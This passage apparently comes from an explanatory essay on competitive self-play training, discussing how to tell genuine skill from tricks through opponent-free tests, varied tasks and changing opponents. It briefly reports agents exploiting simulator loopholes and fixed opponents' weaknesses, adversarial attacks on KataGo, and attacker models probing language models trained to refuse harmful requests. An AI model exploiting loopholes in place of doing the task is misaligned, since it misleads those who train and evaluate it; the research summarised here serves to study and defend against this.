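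Testing an agent without its opponent gives clearer evidence of whether its skill depends on the contest. The contorted blocker shows no sign of being able to run or even stand, so its behaviour has little use without a runner to confuse. Researchers can test a hider on building a shelter with no seekers present, and a language model on maths problems without an opponent. Success shows that the skill does not depend on the contest. Failure is less conclusive because the agent may still have learned something that further training would bring out, which is why Baker and colleagues retrained their agents before comparing them.

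In a transfer test, an agent trained through competition should also do better than one trained for just as long without it. Otherwise, the improvement may have come from extra practice or from imitating a better player.

### What favours skill and what favours tricks

Training against a fixed opponent rewards tricks, because an agent that finds a weakness can exploit it in every game. When Liu and colleagues trained language models against fixed opponents, the models learned to exploit the opponents' strategies. An opponent that keeps improving can correct such weaknesses, but only those that come up in play.

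Varying the task also helps, since a trick that works in one game is less likely to work in many. In hide-and-seek, fewer strategies emerged when the researchers varied the walls and objects less. Li and colleagues kept the number of example games fixed and increased the number of game families from 4 to 23, which raised the smaller Qwen model's average score from 59.1 to 63.5 per cent.

The outcome also depends on what it takes to win. Competition can reward an ability that is useful elsewhere, such as careful reasoning, if that is the easiest way to win. But if an agent can exploit a loophole in the simulator or confuse its opponent, competition rewards that instead. Gleave and colleagues found that wrestling robots with humanoid bodies were easier to confuse than four-legged ones, perhaps because their humanoid opponents had more joints whose positions could mislead them.

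Adding opponents helps less if they all exploit the same weakness. In the nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo, every attacker used some form of the ring-shaped group, and the defended program remained vulnerable to new variants. Zong and colleagues describe a similar problem when language models are trained to refuse harmful requests: the attacking model can end up using only a few kinds of attack. One system addresses this by making each attack stop working once it has been found, so the attacker has to keep looking for new kinds.
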